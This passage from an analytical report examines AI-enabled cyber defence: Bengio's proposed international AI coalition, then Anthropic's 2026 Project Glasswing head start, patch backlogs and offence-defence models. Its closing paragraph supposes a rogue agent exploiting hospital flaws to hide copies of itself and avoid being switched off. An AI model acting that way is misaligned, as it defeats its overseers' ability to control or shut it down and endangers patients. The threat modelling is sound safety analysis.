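A defender strong enough to stop every rogue agent could also help its owner dominate everyone else. Bengio now thinks an AI-enabled dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he believes he has found a way to prevent such accidents. He therefore wants a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI together. The members would promise to build it safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. They would also need ways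 to verify that everyone complied. Ideally the coalition would start with democracies and eventually include the whole world.

A coalition could also help pay for a defence that each country might otherwise leave to others. Ten governments sharing the cost could afford much more than LawZero can. Bengio thinks countries that can't match the American companies' spending might overtake them by backing a different method, such as his own.

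Wiblin worried that the coalition might oppress countries outside it, that one member might seize control, or that leaders might use the AI against their own citizens. Unlike companies, governments have armies. Bengio answered that members would need to make clear commitments, and that a group of governments could better withstand one that turned bad. His answer is reasonable as long as no member can run the system alone. If one government secretly copied the weights, the others could no longer restrain it by voting.

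Countries outside the coalition would have made no promises, so the coalition would still need a defence against them. A rival that saw ten governments building a superintelligent agent would have only their word that the agent was for defence, and might feel threatened and build its own. The coalition could let the rival's inspectors examine the project, but what they saw might help the rival build an agent.

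## Project Glasswing: what a head start gave defenders in 2026

In 2026, defenders got a powerful agent before most attackers did. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. The company gave it to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone, so that they could secure their software first. This is the best test so far of the EA Forum commenter's claim that a late attacker would have to beat defenders who already had strong AI. The defenders found flaws much faster than before, but many of the people who had to fix them couldn't keep up.

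### Who got the model

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

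The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Without human steering, Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic described in detail.

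On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with that reach makes sense because a supplier that fixes its code protects all its customers. But a typical hospital was not a partner and had to wait for its suppliers to fix their code.

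### How long the head start lasted

The public got a model of the same class nine weeks after the April announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. The release shortened the defenders' head start but didn't necessarily end it, because an attacker would have had to get past the safeguards.

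Three days later defenders lost access too, when the US government had Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. According to MeriTalk, the government restored some users' access to Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, on 27 June and lifted its export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

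Other companies weren't far behind. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) disagrees about exploits, at least for the ordinary GPT-5.5, noting that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

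Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

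A seven-month lead over the trend may have given defenders more than seven months, because the trend describes the best models and a criminal might have to wait longer for one without safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, or roughly eight to 14 months after the April announcement. Seven months is reasonable for a worked example, given how soon open models usually catch up, but the true figure differs between a criminal gang and a government with its own AI laboratory.

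The head start also depended on which company built such a model first. If a less careful developer had done so and published the weights, defenders would have received the model on the same day as everyone else. And Anthropic had to build a dangerous agent before it could give defenders early access to it, which is the dilemma that strict restraint creates.

### Was Mythos better at finding flaws?

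Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In April, the number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided.

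If older models could already find most of these flaws, attackers could have been using them to look too. Restricting Mythos would then mainly have denied attackers its ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Defenders also benefited from that ability, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so they spend less time investigating false alarms.

### Finding was faster than fixing

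By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Outsiders can't tell how many flaws in the partners' software remain unfixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix their own software, and that Anthropic's public figures don't include those repairs. The figures cover only the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

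The table follows those projects over time. The May counts of reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the September counts from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November counts from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). A maintainer looks after an open-source project, often as a volunteer.

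| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

A much lower figure has had more publicity. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. KIberblick compared the two counts and found that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the ledger doesn't yet mark it as fixed. The choice of count greatly changes the recent trend, since the ledger gained 15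 fixes between September and November while the dashboard gained 208.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but it is still low. From May to November, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and patched about 530 more flaws, so the backlog grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

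Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment. In May it had given three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw, some patches had no public notice, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 39% of those flaws more than five months later. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic later stopped counting some reports that turned out to be duplicates, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

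Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so if the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slow cases.

### Why some projects fell behind

Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the first 34 he looked at, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Stenberg still had to spend time on the false alarms. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so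 it probably had fewer real flaws left to find.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing other programs, had nearly the opposite experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 detailed reports at one in the morning and finding no false alarms among them. Pancake maintains the project's more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and its policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours. Pancake compares this with Firefox, where more than 100 developers spent roughly two months on the 271 fixes. Radare2 needs more people rather than the better reports that would help curl.

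Anthropic's original support was mostly $100 million of credits, 25 times its donations to open-source groups. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which was a sensible correction. In October, Anthropic also started a scanner that maintainers could request. The company sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, which saved its reviewers time but left the maintainers to do the checking.

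AI could write more of the fixes too. Companies used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks in May, mostly in their own code. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely produced complete fixes for six difficult flaws. To count as a success, a patch had to block every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often blocked only some of them, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases don't show how often AI fails on easy ones. For now, an expert has to check each patch, so writing patches faster removes only part of the delay.

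### The repair-time condition

A head start protects people from a given flaw only if

time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < length of the head start.

The time to fix a flaw includes checking it, reporting it to someone who can repair it, and installing the patch. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

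Suppose the head start is seven months. A browser company takes a month to find a flaw, a month to fix it and three months to get the fix onto users' computers. That is five months, so its users are protected two months before the head start ends. Now suppose a volunteer maintains software that hospitals use in their drug pumps. Finding a flaw in it also takes a month, but the report waits in a queue, so the fix takes five months. Installation takes another three, which brings the total to nine months and gives attackers two months to use the flaw.

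Users don't all install a fix on the same day, though. If half of those who still need it install it each month, the share that remains exposed when attackers catch up is

exposed share = (1/2)^(head start − months until the fix is ready).

The table applies this to the browser, whose fix is ready after two months, and the pump software, whose fix is ready after six. The possible head starts are Epoch AI's central estimate of Mythos's lead and the two ends of that estimate's interval.

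| Head start | Browser users still exposed | Pumps still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 100% |
| 7 months | 3% | 50% |
| 13 months | 0.05% | 0.8% |

With a seven-month head start, speeding up the pump fix by four months would protect as many pumps as extending the head start by the same amount. Paying another maintainer is probably easier than persuading every rival laboratory to wait.

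Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An open model has already done this with Firefox. Once a fix is public, attackers may no longer need a model that can find the flaw on its own, so users need to install the fix quickly even if the head start has months left.

One round of repairs also doesn't protect software forever. The radare2 maintainer had already fixed all the flaws that an OpenAI programme found earlier in the year, and Mythos still found 372 more. Defenders may need early access to each new generation of models, and enough time to deal with the flaws it finds.

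### When more searching helps defenders

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied a more general version of this problem in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). The offence-defence balance is how much each side must invest to win. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their result for cybersecurity, extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low. When overall investment is high, it tends to help defenders, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and defenders eventually fix them all.

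A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share s of them, and defenders fix a share f of the ones they find before attackers can use them. The number that attackers can use is then

100 × s × (1 − f × s).

The table compares defenders who fix everything they find with defenders who fix 12%, the patched share on Anthropic's dashboard in November.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix 12% |
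|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

In this model, when both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, provided defenders fix everything they find. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, attackers always benefit. Giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws could therefore make hospitals less safe until repairs speed up.

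This exaggerates the danger for real open-source projects. The 12% includes many reports that were only weeks old in November, and maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will also tend to find the same flaws, so fewer would be known only to the attacker. But real programs change, and each update can add new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is little help to companies that don't invest in defence at all.

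*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to find ways to shift the balance towards defence than to decide which side it favours. Glasswing supports this, since the same model protected Firefox and radare2 to very different degrees, mainly because the two projects had different numbers of people available to repair the code.

### Why biology would be harder

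Defenders can distribute a software fix much faster than a vaccine. They also usually have the source code and can search it before attackers see the product, whereas with germs there is no short list of possibilities for defenders to exhaust.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of extra investment varied greatly between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies this to biology. An excellent model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a slightly worse model. If so, biologists with a seven-month head start could still fail to protect people, unless they used it to prepare general protection such as masks and ventilation.

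Some software is harder to patch than Firefox, and in that way is closer to biology. A hospital may have to test a drug pump's update before a technician can install it, and if the maker of an old machine has closed, there may be nobody left to write a fix.

### What attackers did with the flaws

More security flaws became public in 2026 than in any earlier year. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of the flaws. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any previous full year.

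If the total has doubled and the share that attackers use has stayed at 1.4%, they are using about twice as many flaws as before. Some of these may be old flaws that would have remained secret in a different year, so the number of successful attacks may not have doubled.

Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic by 9 November, or about 0.5%. At the general rate of exploitation, we'd expect six. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if Glasswing had worked, because an attacker can't do much with a flaw that everybody has already fixed. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how people rank them.

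To know how many attacks Glasswing prevented, we'd need to see a 2026 in which Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Researchers could make a weaker comparison between similar programs inside and outside the project. Even that would be difficult, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important, and such organisations tend to have better security teams and more determined attackers.

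The exploitation figures also describe attacks by people, or by AI that people direct, so they are weak evidence about an agent with goals of its own. Most criminals need only one flaw that gets them into the systems of a victim who will pay. A gang that knew of 50 open flaws in hospital systems might use two of them and demand a ransom, after which other hospitals would learn what to fix. An agent that wanted to avoid being switched off could use all 50 to hide copies of itself, and it would have no reason to reveal the attack by demanding a ransom.
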